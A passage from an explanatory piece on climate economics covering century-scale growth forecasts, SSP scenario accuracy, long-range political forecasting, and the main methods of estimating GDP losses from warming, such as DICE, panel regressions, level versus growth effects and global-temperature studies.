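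This leaves open whether anyone can forecast the economy of 2100. If recessions and booms cancel out over a century, as most weather does in a climate projection, average growth might be predictable even though individual years are not.

### Growth over a century

Averaging over more years narrows the range of likely growth rates, but not the range of likely incomes. For a typical country in the model built by Müller and colleagues, the 67% range for average annual growth is 2.7 percentage points wide over the next 50 years and 2.2 points wide over the next 100, a narrowing we would expect if good and bad decades partly cancelled out. But because growth compounds, if two economies start out equal, a gap of 2.7 points a year makes one about four times the size of the other after 50 years, and a gap of 2.2 points makes it about nine times the size after 100. No known process limits world income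 the way heat loss to space limits warming.

Müller and colleagues project that world income per person will grow by 2.0% a year over 100 years, with a 67% range from 1.1% to 3.0%. Income would multiply by about seven at the central rate, three at the low end and nineteen at the high end. There is a one-in-three chance that the result falls outside this range.

Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus got similar numbers in *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (2018), which compared a survey of economists with a statistical projection. Their median for growth in world income per person from 2010 to 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is about a two-thirds chance that growth will average between 1.0% and 3.2% a year. The agreement is only limited reassurance, because their statistical projection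 used an earlier method by Müller and Watson.

Müller and colleagues also tested their model by fitting it only to data up to 1977, 1987 or 1997 and comparing its forecasts with what happened over the next 20 to 40 years. If the ranges were right, about a quarter of countries should have finished in the lowest quarter of their range. Roughly half did in the forecasts from 1977, so these were too optimistic about how countries would do relative to the common trend. The forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did reasonably well. The common trend was much harder to test because the team had only six forecasts of it, and those overlapped.

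We can also learn very little from a century of data about how far the long-run growth rate is likely to drift. Müller and colleagues had to start with an assumption about this, and 118 years of data barely changed it. When they assumed more drift, the central forecast fell and the range widened, so the ranges depend partly on judgement. The forecasts also extrapolate from a century in which the world warmed by only about 1°C, so the data would not include a type of damage that appears only at 3°C.

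The results for single countries are more relevant to collapse. Liberia's income per person fell very far during its civil wars, and the 90% range for 50 years ahead includes incomes below its 1960s level. National economies can stay depressed for generations, and a forecasting model should allow for that. But Liberia declined while the world economy kept growing, so its case is poor evidence for a decline everywhere at once.

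### The growth built into climate scenarios

Climate researchers mostly work with five scenarios called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). Each describes a different future for population, technology and politics. Income per person grows by an average of about 1.0% a year to 2100 in SSP3, where regions are rivals, and 2.8% in SSP5, where fossil fuels drive fast growth.

In *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (2020), Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues compared scenarios that assumed no climate policy with what happened between 2005 and 2017. Emissions from energy grew more slowly than in 73% of the SSP scenarios and 83% of the IPCC's previous set, mainly because income per person grew more slowly than the modellers had assumed. Their population figures were quite accurate. The 2008–2009 recession accounts for nearly all of the growth error in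 rich countries, but little of it in most other regions.

Twelve years is a short test, and earlier scenarios erred in the other direction. In the 2000s, researchers found that emissions were rising faster than in most of the fossil-heavy scenarios published in 2000, partly because of unexpected economic growth.

Part of the recent error came from the IMF's growth forecasts, which fed into the SSPs and have tended to be too high, especially for poorer regions and longer horizons. In *A simple economic forecasting approach outperforms the IMF*, Langendorf, Burgess and Tilman (2021) fitted a single curve to countries' growth rates against their incomes. Its forecasts would have been more accurate than the IMF's at horizons of three to five years. Extended to 2100, the curve gives a world income per person less than a quarter of that in SSP5.

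Burgess's group returned to the subject with two economic models, whose results the University of Colorado announced in *Study suggests 21st century economic growth will be slower than expected* (2023). In both models the world economy keeps growing, but more slowly than most economists had expected, and poor countries take longer to catch up. The scenario economists had treated as the worst case for growth may be closer to the best case. Burgess stressed that this would still be "a world that is richer than today", and one more equal across countries. Slower growth would lower emissions but also leave less money for sea walls and public debt.

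Economists disagree about how likely very high growth and emissions are. Christensen and colleagues calculated that, if growth is as uncertain as their survey implied, greenhouse gas concentrations have a greater than 35% chance of exceeding those in the IPCC's most extreme scenario. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) judges growth at the top of their range unlikely, given the trends of the past century. Welch (2024), in *The IPCC Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs)*, calls all five SSP baselines "highly implausible" compared with historical data, and expects forcing of about 6.5 watts per square metre, with a plausible range from 4.5 to 7.0. IIASA, the Austrian research institute that hosts the SSP database, says updated GDP and population projections for the scenarios came out in 2025.

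Forecasts based on past trends could also be too low. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and members of the public about US growth. The median answer in each group was 2.5% a year, against about 1.7% in long-run forecasts from government agencies and private forecasters. If AI systems surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists expected growth of 3.5% by 2050. The experts disagreed more about how such systems would affect the economy than about how soon they would arrive. By comparison, *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) uses projections of average US growth falling from 1.7% in 2021 to 1.5% for most of the century.

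### Can anyone forecast slow political change?

Many of the ways climate damage could lead to collapse involve politics, where long-range forecasts are even rarer. The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored experts' political predictions over one to five years and found that specialists often did no better than well-informed outsiders. A few of his questions from 1988 and 1997 covered periods of up to 25 years, so he could score them only in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for questions about which states would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change.

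The team used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect score is 0, and saying 50% every time gives 0.25. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

| Subject | Specialists' average score | Generalists' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

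The specialists were clearly better on nuclear weapons, where they also beat a rule that assigned every country the true average frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Expertise gave no advantage on borders. Accuracy fell in both subjects as forecasts looked further ahead, but about two and a half times faster for borders. So there is some hope for long-range political forecasting, at least for things that change slowly and have visible warning signs, such as a weapons programme.

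Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988, four of them nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997. Of the countries on the nuclear list, only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. Forecasters had to answer in steps of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. A follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, suggests that the high scores came partly from easy questions and partly from unusually good forecasters. A commentary, *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, rightly credits the study with scoring every answer instead of "cherry picking" a famous success or failure.

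A worldwide collapse would not have qualified for this study. Tetlock's team chose subjects in which between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years, because forecasters can't show much skill on something that almost never happens. There has been no collapse of a modern world economy to learn from. People also handle small repeated risks badly. If the chance of an event is *f* each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

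1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

Nobody knows whether the annual risk of economic collapse, *f*, is 1% or a hundredth of that. Over a century, a 1% annual risk compounds to about 63%, and a 0.01% annual risk to about 1%.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including subject experts and "superforecasters" with proven records, to forecast threats to humanity, including climate change. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to results that AI models later achieved on three standard tests, and the experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. If good forecasters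 can misjudge a major technology over three years, a growth forecast for 2100 needs a wide range in both directions.

### How a climate loss compares with the spread in growth

There are 74 years between 2026 and 2100. If climate damage takes a share *d* of output at the end of that time, and growth would otherwise have averaged *g* a year, income in 2100 as a multiple of today's is

(1 + *g*)^74 × (1 − *d*)

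A 20% climate loss multiplies the result by 0.8:

| Growth without climate damage | Income in 2100 with no climate loss | Income in 2100 with a 20% loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 2.1 times today's | 1.7 times |
| 2% a year | 4.3 times | 3.5 times |
| 3% a year | 8.9 times | 7.1 times |

Assuming 3% growth instead of 1% changes the projection by a factor of more than four, while the climate loss changes it by a factor of 1.25. That loss is equivalent to about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, whereas Müller's 67% range for world growth is 1.9 points wide.

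The climate loss matters even though growth has a larger effect on future income. No doctor can say whether a particular smoker will die at 55 or at 95, but smoking still takes about ten years off the average life. Similarly, growth multiplies income equally with and without further warming, so at any growth rate, warming leaves the world 20% poorer than it would otherwise be. At 2% growth, the income lost in 2100 alone would equal about 87% of the world's current annual output. Governments also have more control over emissions than over the pace of invention, so their decisions may affect the climate loss more than they affect growth.

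The cancellation is not exact, because the damage depends on growth. Fast growth tends to raise emissions, but it also pays for adaptation. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* therefore uses projections that treat population, income and emissions as linked and jointly uncertain, instead of fixing one growth path in advance. The worst combination is slow growth with high damage, because a 20% loss hurts people more when they are poorer.

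The smoking comparison is also limited because doctors can compare millions of smokers with millions of non-smokers, but nobody will ever observe the world economy of 2100 without warming. If income that year is 3.5 times today's, that could reflect either 2% annual growth with a 20% climate loss or 1.7% annual growth with no climate loss.

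## How is warming converted into lost economic output?

The 20% climate loss in the example above was an assumption. Economists estimate the real figure by adding up losses sector by sector, applying one formula to the whole world, measuring how past weather affected growth, or pooling the results of earlier studies. Most of this work produces a damage function, a formula for the share of GDP lost to warming or weather.

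### Adding up losses by sector

Economists can trace each kind of harm from the weather to people's incomes. *Current Understanding of Economic Consequences of Climate Change* (Rising, 2024) uses farming as an example. Warming changes local temperatures, which changes crop yields. Farmers recover part of the loss by switching varieties or planting at a different time. The remaining loss raises prices, and people respond by farming other land, trading more or eating something else. The damage is the welfare loss that remains after these adjustments, plus the cost of making them. Each step requires different expertise, and errors in one step carry over into the next.

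A European research project called COACCH went through this process for nine sectors. Van der Wijst, Bosello and colleagues (2023), in *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature*, describe the steps:

1. Specialist models estimated the physical effects of warming on farming, forestry, fisheries, energy demand, energy supply, labour, river flooding, transport and coasts.
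2. The researchers fed these effects into a model of the world economy with 24 industries, in which prices adjust until supply matches demand.
3. They repeated this for nine combinations of emissions and social scenarios, with milder and more severe physical effects, and with different assumptions about how easily investment moves between regions.
4. They fitted a curve to the results for each region, with a separate curve for sea level because the sea responds slowly to warming.

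For everything except sea level, the curve has the form

share of GDP lost = *b*₁Δ*T* + *b*₂Δ*T*²

where Δ*T* is the warming since 1986–2005 and each region has its own *b*₁ and *b*₂. The team then put these curves into three integrated assessment models. With about 3°C of warming in 2100, the central estimate was a loss of 10–12% of world GDP against baseline, and the high estimate was 18–22%. These totals include an indirect effect. An economy that produces less this year also invests less, so it has fewer machines and buildings next year.

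This method counts only the harms that somebody has modelled. COACCH left out tipping points, and it left out health and ecosystems because a model made of market transactions can't represent them well. Van der Wijst and colleagues think their estimates are probably too low because of these omissions. But they modelled deliberate adaptation only on the coasts, which could make their estimates of other losses too high. Their economic model stops in 2070, so the losses for 2100 come from the fitted curves.

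*Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* uses a similar method in a model called GIVE. It covers only four sectors, but one of them is deaths. GIVE calculates them as

extra deaths = *β* × warming × deaths expected anyway

where *β* is the proportional change in deaths for each degree of warming, which a panel of health experts estimated for ten regions. Suppose, for illustration, that *β* is 1% in a country with a million deaths a year. Warming of 2°C would then cause 20,000 extra deaths a year. The model converts deaths into money using a "value of a statistical life", which measures how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. This was about $10 million for the United States in 2020, and the model scales it in proportion to income. The 20,000 deaths would therefore count as about $200 billion in a country as rich as the United States and $20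 billion in a country with a tenth of its income per person. Economists can defend the scaling as a description of what people are able to pay, but it also means that the total depends partly on an ethical choice.

GIVE's main result is a cost of $185 per tonne of carbon dioxide, not a share of GDP. Deaths account for $90 of this, farming for $84, energy use in buildings for $9 and sea level rise for $2. The farming figure is the least certain, ranging from a gain of $23 to a loss of $263. The sea level figure is low partly because the model assumes the cheapest response for each of more than 12,000 stretches of coast, whether that is to retreat, build defences or stay put, though real governments rarely plan that well.

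The model also assumes that farming's share of the economy shrinks as countries grow richer. If income per person quadruples, farming's share of GDP falls by about a third, so the same crop loss costs a smaller share of income. This fairly describes how economies have developed when food was plentiful. But in a severe food shortage, prices would soar and people would spend much more of their income on food, so farming's share of GDP in normal times is a poor guide to the harm a famine would do.

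### One formula for the whole world

DICE uses a single equation instead of separate sectors. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, presented the current version, DICE-2023. Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues (2026), in *When Forecasts Meet Reality*, an IMF working paper, give the coefficient in its damage function, which is

*Ω* = 0.003467 × *T*²

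Here *Ω* is the share of world output lost and *T* is the warming since pre-industrial times in degrees Celsius. At 3°C, the loss is 0.003467 × 3², or 3.1%.

| Warming | Loss of world output |
|---|---|
| 2°C | 1.4% |
| 3°C | 3.1% |
| 4.5°C | 7.0% |
| 6°C | 12.5% |

DICE-2023 calculates what the world's workers, capital and technology would produce without warming, then multiplies it by 1 − *Ω*, where *Ω* is the fraction of output lost to warming. Under current policies, it projects 3.6°C of warming by 2100 and a 4.4% loss of output.

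The formula makes several simplifying assumptions. Only the global temperature matters, so 3°C of warming does the same damage whether it takes 80 years or 300. Damage is proportional to output, so a rich world loses the same share as a poor one. Damage also rises with the square of warming, which means that going from 5°C to 6°C does about 2.2 times as much damage as going from 2°C to 3°C.

Barrage and Nordhaus calculated the 3.1% loss at 3°C by adding three components. They took 1.6% from a synthesis of published studies and 1% from a study of tipping points, then added 0.5% by judgement to cover missing sectors and harms that nobody has reliably measured. Nearly half of the total therefore comes from one study and an informed guess. Guessing is better than leaving these harms out, which would value them at zero, but another modeller could reasonably have chosen a much larger or smaller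 number.

They calibrated the formula for warming of up to 4°C and say it is not well suited to higher temperatures. There is very little evidence about a hotter world, and a smooth curve can't represent sudden damage beyond a threshold. The 12.5% loss at 6°C comes from putting 6 into the formula, so it is not evidence that the loss would be that small or that it would be larger.

### Learning from past weather

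Sector models and DICE both require researchers to list the ways warming does harm. A panel regression needs no such list because it estimates how total output in the same countries has varied with temperature over many years, whatever the reasons.

In 2012 the economists Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared each country's economic growth in warmer and cooler years. This avoided comparing hot countries with cool ones, whose different histories, institutions and diseases might also explain differences in growth. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* reports that they found a 1°C rise reduced growth in poor countries, while the effect in rich countries was smaller and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Their equation assumed that an extra degree has the same effect in a cold country as in a hot one.

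Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015), in *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production*, dropped that assumption. They used data on 166 countries from 1960 to 2010 and estimated this equation:

ln *y*ᵢₜ − ln *y*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ = *β*₁*T*ᵢₜ + *β*₂*T*ᵢₜ² + *β*₃*P*ᵢₜ + *β*₄*P*ᵢₜ² + *γ*ᵢ + *α*ₜ + *θ*ᵢ₁*t* + *θ*ᵢ₂*t*² + *ε*ᵢₜ

The left-hand side is approximately the growth rate of income per person in country *i* in year *t*. On the right-hand side:

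- *T* and *P* are the country's average temperature and its rainfall that year. The squared terms allow the effect of an extra degree to depend on how warm the country already is.
- *γ*ᵢ is a constant for each country, which removes lasting differences such as culture or geography.
- *α*ₜ is a constant for each year, which removes shocks common to all countries, such as a world recession.
- The two *θ* terms give each country its own smooth trend in growth.
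- *ε* is whatever remains unexplained.

Once the equation has removed all of this, the remaining temperature differences are mostly between unusually warm and unusually cool years in the same country. They come from natural fluctuations in the atmosphere and are close to random. Burke and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which a cool year is the control and a warm year is the treatment.

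Emmerling and colleagues estimated the same equation again with IMF data and got 0.0133 for *β*₁ and −0.0005 for *β*₂. The effect of a small rise in temperature on growth is the derivative of the two temperature terms:

effect per degree = *β*₁ + 2*β*₂*T* = 0.0133 − 0.001*T*

The effect of one degree of warming on economic growth is zero at an average temperature of 13.3°C, close to the 13°C that Burke and colleagues found. Warming raises growth in countries colder than that and lowers it in warmer ones. In a country with an average temperature of 25°C, the effect is 0.0133 − 0.025 = −0.0117, or about 1.2 percentage points less growth per degree of warming.

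| Country's average temperature | Effect of one more degree on annual growth |
|---|---|
| 5°C | +0.8 percentage points |
| 13.3°C | none |
| 20°C | −0.7 points |
| 25°C | −1.2 points |

Burke and colleagues project the damage from climate change by taking each country's future temperature, calculating how much growth would differ from growth at its 1980–2010 temperature, and adding the difference to an assumed growth rate. They repeat this for every year, and the effects compound. With the coefficients above, a country that warmed from 25°C to 27°C would grow about 2.5 percentage points more slowly in every later year.

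Their main projection, which assumes very high emissions and fast economic growth, puts world output in 2100 at 23% below baseline, with a 29% chance that warming raises output instead. Average income in the poorest 40% of countries is 75% below baseline, while the richest 20% gain slightly because most of them are cool. Assuming slow growth instead of fast growth raises the share of countries that end up poorer than they are today from 5% to 43%.

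The method's main weakness is that it treats a permanently warmer climate as a long series of unusually warm years. Permanent warming may do less harm per degree than an unexpected hot year because people adapt, but it could also do more because some ways of coping are temporary. A farmer can get through one dry summer by pumping groundwater or spending savings, but can't do this indefinitely. Burke and colleagues found nearly the same relationship in 1960–1989 as in 1990–2010, and similar responses in rich and poor countries. This counts against the idea that wealth or experience has already made economies much less sensitive to heat, but it is little guide to how they would respond to much greater warming.

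The regression also leaves out some kinds of damage, such as sea level rise. Because *α*ₜ removes anything that affects all countries at once, the regression would not pick up the cost of a hot year that raised food prices everywhere. Van der Wijst and colleagues call such regressions "black boxes", because nobody can be sure that a link between temperature and growth will last without knowing what causes it. In the version that Emmerling and colleagues estimated, temperature and rainfall explain only 0.3% of the variation in growth that remains after the country, year and trend terms.

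Matthew Kahn and colleagues (2021) built adaptation into their regression by relating growth to changes in the gap between each year's temperature and the country's average over previous decades. With a 30-year average, a country that warms steadily by 0.02°C a year stays about 0.3°C above that average. If the warming stops, the gap closes within 30 years. Damage therefore depends on how much faster a country warms than it used to, not on how hot it gets. Using a longer average, such as 50 years, assumes that people adapt more slowly.

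### Level effects and growth effects

The size of projected long-run losses depends most on whether heat affects the level of output or its growth rate. A level effect lowers output while the heat lasts but leaves later growth rates unchanged. A growth effect lowers the growth rate, so the losses compound.

Suppose an economy would grow by 2% a year without further warming. A level effect of 1% leaves output 1% lower in every year. A growth effect that cuts growth from 2% to 1% leaves output after *n* years at (1.01/1.02)^*n* of what it would have been:

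| Years of warming | Loss from a 1% level effect | Loss when growth falls from 2% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9% |
| 50 | 1% | 39% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |

Level effects and growth effects cause the same loss after one year, so economists can't distinguish them from a single hot year. They have to see what happens when the temperature returns to normal. If the hot year had only a level effect, output returns to its old path and growth is unusually high the following year, whereas after a growth effect output stays on a lower path.

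Economists look for the rebound by adding earlier years' temperatures to the regression. Dell, Jones and Olken found signs that temperature affected growth for at least ten years. Burke and colleagues found that adding earlier years made their estimates less certain but did not remove the average harm from heat. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* calls their evidence for permanent growth effects suggestive but statistically ambiguous.

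A regression that uses growth data can still produce a level effect. In 2020 Matthias Kalkuhl and Leonie Wenz related growth to the change in temperature over the current and previous year, not to temperature itself. Once a country's temperature settles at a new level, the change is zero and growth returns to normal. With the coefficients that Emmerling and colleagues list for this regression, a country that warms from 25°C to 26°C ends up about 3.5% poorer than it would have been without the warming, and the gap stays constant. With the Burke coefficients, the same warming leaves it about 45% poorer after 50 years, and the gap keeps widening.

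An intermediate possibility is that growth could stay low for several years after a rise in temperature and then recover. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* reports that studies of US growth increasingly find such lasting but impermanent effects, and that the projected loss is much smaller if the effect is even slightly less than permanent. A forecast of enormous damage from a growth effect therefore needs good evidence that the effect continues for many decades, and a significant drop in growth during hot years isn't enough.

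The uncertainty also matters for policy. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) works out the best climate policy for each of 100 versions of a climate-economy model, then tests how each policy would perform if a different version were correct. The largest losses mostly came from cutting emissions too slowly when warming does lasting damage to economic growth. This is a good argument for guarding against growth effects, but it does not make them more probable.

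### Pooling published estimates

A meta-analysis treats each published estimate as a data point of warming and loss. The analyst fits a curve through the points and may adjust for differences between studies, such as whether they included catastrophic risks. Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner produced one of the most widely used meta-analyses. Barrage and Nordhaus take a loss of 9% at 3°C as a reasonable middle value from its preferred results. In a quadratic formula like the one in DICE, this gives a coefficient of 0.09/3² = 0.01 and a loss of 4% at 2°C, about three times the DICE figure.

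Pooling studies reduces the influence of any single one, but the studies are not independent. According to the 2021 article *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty*, Howard and Sterner's curve draws partly on estimates from DICE and a similar model called FUND. DICE takes part of its own coefficient from a synthesis of the literature, so the same evidence can count more than once. If most of the studies leave out the same harm, averaging them will not correct the omission.

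The estimates also measure different things. With a simple level effect, each temperature corresponds to a single loss, but with a growth effect, the loss also depends on how long the world has been warm. The loss at 3°C will then be larger in 2150 than in 2100 even if the temperature stays the same. Anyone plotting Burke's results on a graph of damage against warming therefore has to choose a date and a path of warming first.

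### What GDP leaves out

GDP measures production, and much of the harm from climate change does not directly reduce production. If a heatwave kills mostly retired people, GDP hardly changes and GDP per person may even rise. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* puts the harm to the country from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2030 at $10 to $65 based on GDP alone, and at $46 to $99 when deaths from heat and wildfire smoke are added.

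The loss of a species or a coral reef affects GDP only through things that people sell, such as fish or hotel rooms. Losses in small or poor countries also have little effect on world GDP, as the example of island states showed. Rising argues that a full account of economic risk should cover inequality, disasters and non-market harm as well as lost income.

GDP can rise because of a disaster. Statisticians do not subtract destroyed buildings from GDP, but they count the work of replacing them. Suppose a flood destroys $10 billion of houses and stops $1 billion of production. The next year, builders who would have been out of work do $4 billion of repairs. GDP is $1 billion lower in the first year and $4 billion higher in the second, although the country is much worse off. If the builders would have been busy elsewhere, the repairs replace other projects and GDP may not rise.

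Spending on adaptation causes a similar problem. Air conditioners and sea walls add to GDP when people buy or build them, even if they only keep people as comfortable and safe as before. Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026), a fact sheet on the costs of climate change, warns against treating this spending as damage, because it can prevent larger losses later. It also notes that some local losses are gains elsewhere, for example when firms or tourists move to a cooler region. Economists therefore can't find the total cost by adding up repair bills.

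Estimates that look alike can also measure different things. Burke and colleagues estimate changes in GDP. Barrage and Nordhaus describe the 1.6% in their literature synthesis as "GDP-equivalent", which means it can include harm to people's welfare, converted into an equal loss of income. Factories and offices could therefore work much as before despite a large GDP-equivalent loss. A very large number of people could also die while GDP fell only slightly.

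## Why do estimates of long-run damage disagree so widely?

Published estimates of the cost of about 3°C of warming now range from 2% of world income to more than 50%. In *Estimating the economic costs of physical damage*, the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility describes a near-consensus that warming lowers output, but a wide range of estimates of how much.

The lowest current estimates include 3.1% in DICE and about 2% in *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change* (Tol, 2024), which fitted curves to 69 estimates from 39 studies. *Methodology Matters* (Howard and Sterner, 2025) pooled 105 estimates from 38 studies and found damage several times as large. *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?* (Nath, Ramey and Klenow, 2025) reached a similar figure using new estimates. The highest estimates come from *Reconsidering the macroeconomic damage of severe warming*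 (Neal, Newell and Pitman, 2025) and *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024), which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in revised form in 2026.

| Source | Loss | Warming | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tol | about 2% | 3°C | pre-industrial climate |
| Barrage and Nordhaus | 3.1% | 3°C | pre-industrial climate |
| Howard and Sterner | 7.1–12.6% | 3°C | pre-industrial climate |
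| Nath and colleagues | 8–13% | 3.7°C, in 2099 | no warming |
| Neal and colleagues | about 40% | very high emissions in 2100 (about 4.4°C) | low emissions (about 1.8°C) |
| Bilal and Känzig | 53% (29–77%) | 3°C, in 2100 | the climate of 2024 |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Tol's figure is a loss of welfare expressed as income, while Bilal and Känzig's is a loss of GDP per person. DICE's 3.1% includes damage from warming that has already happened, and its formula gives only about 2.4% for the further rise from 1.4°C to 3°C. Bilal and Känzig count only future warming, but they assume that a 3°C world is 2°C warmer than 2024. If the remaining rise is 1.6°C, their estimate drops to a little over 40%. That is still about 17 times DICE's 2.4%, so differences in definition explain very little of the gap.

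Even with most of these losses, the world would be richer than it is today. If income per person would otherwise grow by 2% a year, a 53% loss in 2100 would leave it at about 2.1 times today's level. A 77% loss, the top of Bilal and Känzig's 95% confidence interval, would leave it at about today's level.

### How long the damage lasts

Among studies that use each country's own temperature, the biggest disagreement is over whether heat has a level effect or a growth effect. Nath and colleagues think that the truth lies in between, because countries learn from each other. Their model of technology is

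technology this year ∝ *μ* × (own technology last year)^(1 − *ω*) × (frontier technology last year)^*ω*

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The frontier is the technology of the most advanced countries. *μ* is how efficiently a country invents and adopts technology, and *ω* is how much it builds on the frontier rather than on its own past technology.

If heat permanently lowers *μ* by 1% in one country, the country falls 1% behind its old path in the first year. In each later year it loses another 1% but also makes up a share *ω* of the existing gap, so the gap levels off at about 1%/*ω*. The country ends up 1% behind if *ω* is 1, and roughly 10% behind after several decades if *ω* is 0.1. The gap keeps growing forever only if *ω* is exactly zero, meaning the country learns nothing from abroad.

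There is good evidence that *ω* is above zero. Advanced countries grow at similar rates however many patents they produce. Income gaps between countries last a long time, but gaps in growth rates mostly don't. Productivity growth in rich countries also explains a modest part of growth elsewhere.

Nath and colleagues then measured how long the effects of a hot year last, using data from 1960 to 2019. In a country with an average temperature of 25°C, an unexpected 1°C rise lowered GDP by about 1% that year and by slightly more five years later. Some of the extra warmth also persisted, about 40% of it after one year and about 20% after five, so the lasting loss can't be attributed to a brief shock. Nath and colleagues therefore divided the total loss of GDP over ten years by the total extra warmth. For example, if output were 1% lower for ten years and the extra warmth added up to three "degree-years",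 a permanent 1°C rise would lower output by about 10/3, or 3.3%.

The resulting loss of 8–13% of world GDP is three to six times the loss from a pure level effect and 25–70% less than the loss from a permanent growth effect. The differences are much greater in hot regions. In sub-Saharan Africa, the projected loss is 5% with a level effect, 21% with Nath's method and 88% with a permanent growth effect. In Europe, the projection is a gain of 0.6% with Nath's method and a near doubling of income with a permanent growth effect.

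This is a strong argument against projections in which warming makes some countries boom indefinitely while others decline, but a weaker one against a slowdown everywhere at once. If warming reduced innovation in the most technologically advanced countries, all countries could slow together without their incomes diverging. Nath and colleagues allow for some of this, which adds nearly one percentage point to the loss, but they say they have no direct evidence for the effect on innovation.

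Some of the spread in published estimates comes from inputs unrelated to persistence. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* ran the equations from several studies with the same projections of growth, emissions and climate. The equations that allow damage to persist for a while gave US losses of 0.4% to 3.4% in 2100, a lower and narrower range than the original studies reported. The higher figures in that range came from newer methods like Nath's. This result for one rich country can't be scaled up to the world, but it shows that using the same inputs removes some of the disagreement.

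### Local weather or the global climate

Bilal and Känzig argue that the yearly constant in regressions like Burke's, which removes shocks common to all countries, also removes most of the damage from the estimate. They related world GDP per person to global temperature, using one data set covering 43 countries since 1860 and another covering 173 since 1960.

They separated unexpected swings in global temperature from the long-run trend, then tracked GDP for ten years after each swing. In the data from 1960 onward, a swing scaled to 1°C led to a GDP loss that peaked at 14% after six years, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 22%. In the longer data set, the loss peaked at 18% after five years. Like Nath and colleagues, they adjusted for how long the warmth lasted, and concluded that a permanent 1°C rise lowers world GDP per person by 22% to 34%. When they applied the same procedure to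 each country's own temperature, the loss was only about 3%, and they could not distinguish it from zero. Most of the gap between their estimate and earlier ones therefore comes from using global temperature instead of each country's own.

Their explanation is that droughts, storms and heavy rain depend on the state of the oceans and atmosphere worldwide, and only weakly on a country's average temperature. Ocean temperatures account for most of the effect they found. Extreme heat, drought, wind and rain account for about half of it, and the other half has no specific explanation yet.

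The main difficulty is that there is only one global average temperature per year, so data on 173 countries over 60 years still contain only 60 readings of it, and several of those may come from the same El Niño. Natural swings are no more than a few tenths of a degree, so economists have to scale up the response several times to estimate the effect of a full degree. Without a separate constant for each year in the regression, a world recession that happens to follow a warm spell can look like climate damage. For instance, the 1973 oil crisis came shortly after the El Niño of 1972–73.

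Bilal and Känzig's estimates hardly changed when they controlled for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, or when they left out El Niño and volcanic eruptions. They also found similar results in separate periods, including 1860–1928, so one coincidence is unlikely to have produced the whole effect. But these checks reuse a small number of global temperature swings, and the confidence interval is wide even if the method is right.

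Neal and colleagues estimated three well-known equations with data on 169 countries, first using only local weather and then adding global average temperature and rainfall. The equations came from Burke's paper, Kahn's paper, and a 2024 paper by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz that *Nature* has since retracted. The table gives the median loss in 2100 from very high emissions compared with low emissions.

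| Equation | Local weather only | Global weather added |
|---|---|---|
| Burke | 28% | 86% |
| Kahn | 4% | 19% |
| Kotz | 11% | 40% |

One possible reason is that trade protects countries from local losses. A country with a failed harvest can usually import food from countries that had a good one, but not if a hot year causes failures in many places at once. Neal and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for future research to test. Their method has the same weakness as Bilal and Känzig's, which is that adding countries does not add readings of global temperature.

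With 2% annual growth, only the 86% loss in the table would leave the world poorer than it is today. But very high emissions usually require fast growth. At the 2.8% a year assumed in SSP5, income would rise about eightfold, and an 86% loss would leave it slightly above the present level.

A model described by the Grantham Research Institute gives an intermediate result. It counts days above 30°C and allows damage in one country to affect others. In the model, world output in 2019 was about 5% lower than it would have been if temperatures had not risen since 1991, a loss at least 50% larger than earlier methods had found. This supports the view that studying countries in isolation misses some of the damage. But Bilal and Känzig's figures would imply an eventual loss of at least 11% from the warming in that period, which was only about half a degree.

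### Temperatures nobody has observed

All of these projections go beyond the climates in the data. Nath and colleagues call their projections for already hot countries "tenuous", since no country in their sample has experienced the temperatures those places will reach. This uncertainty greatly affects the total because hot countries suffer most of the projected damage. Bilal and Känzig likewise assume that large, expected and permanent warming has the same effect per degree as small, unexpected and temporary warming.

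Pooling studies doesn't avoid the problem. The preferred formula in a January 2026 presentation by Howard and Sterner has three parts:

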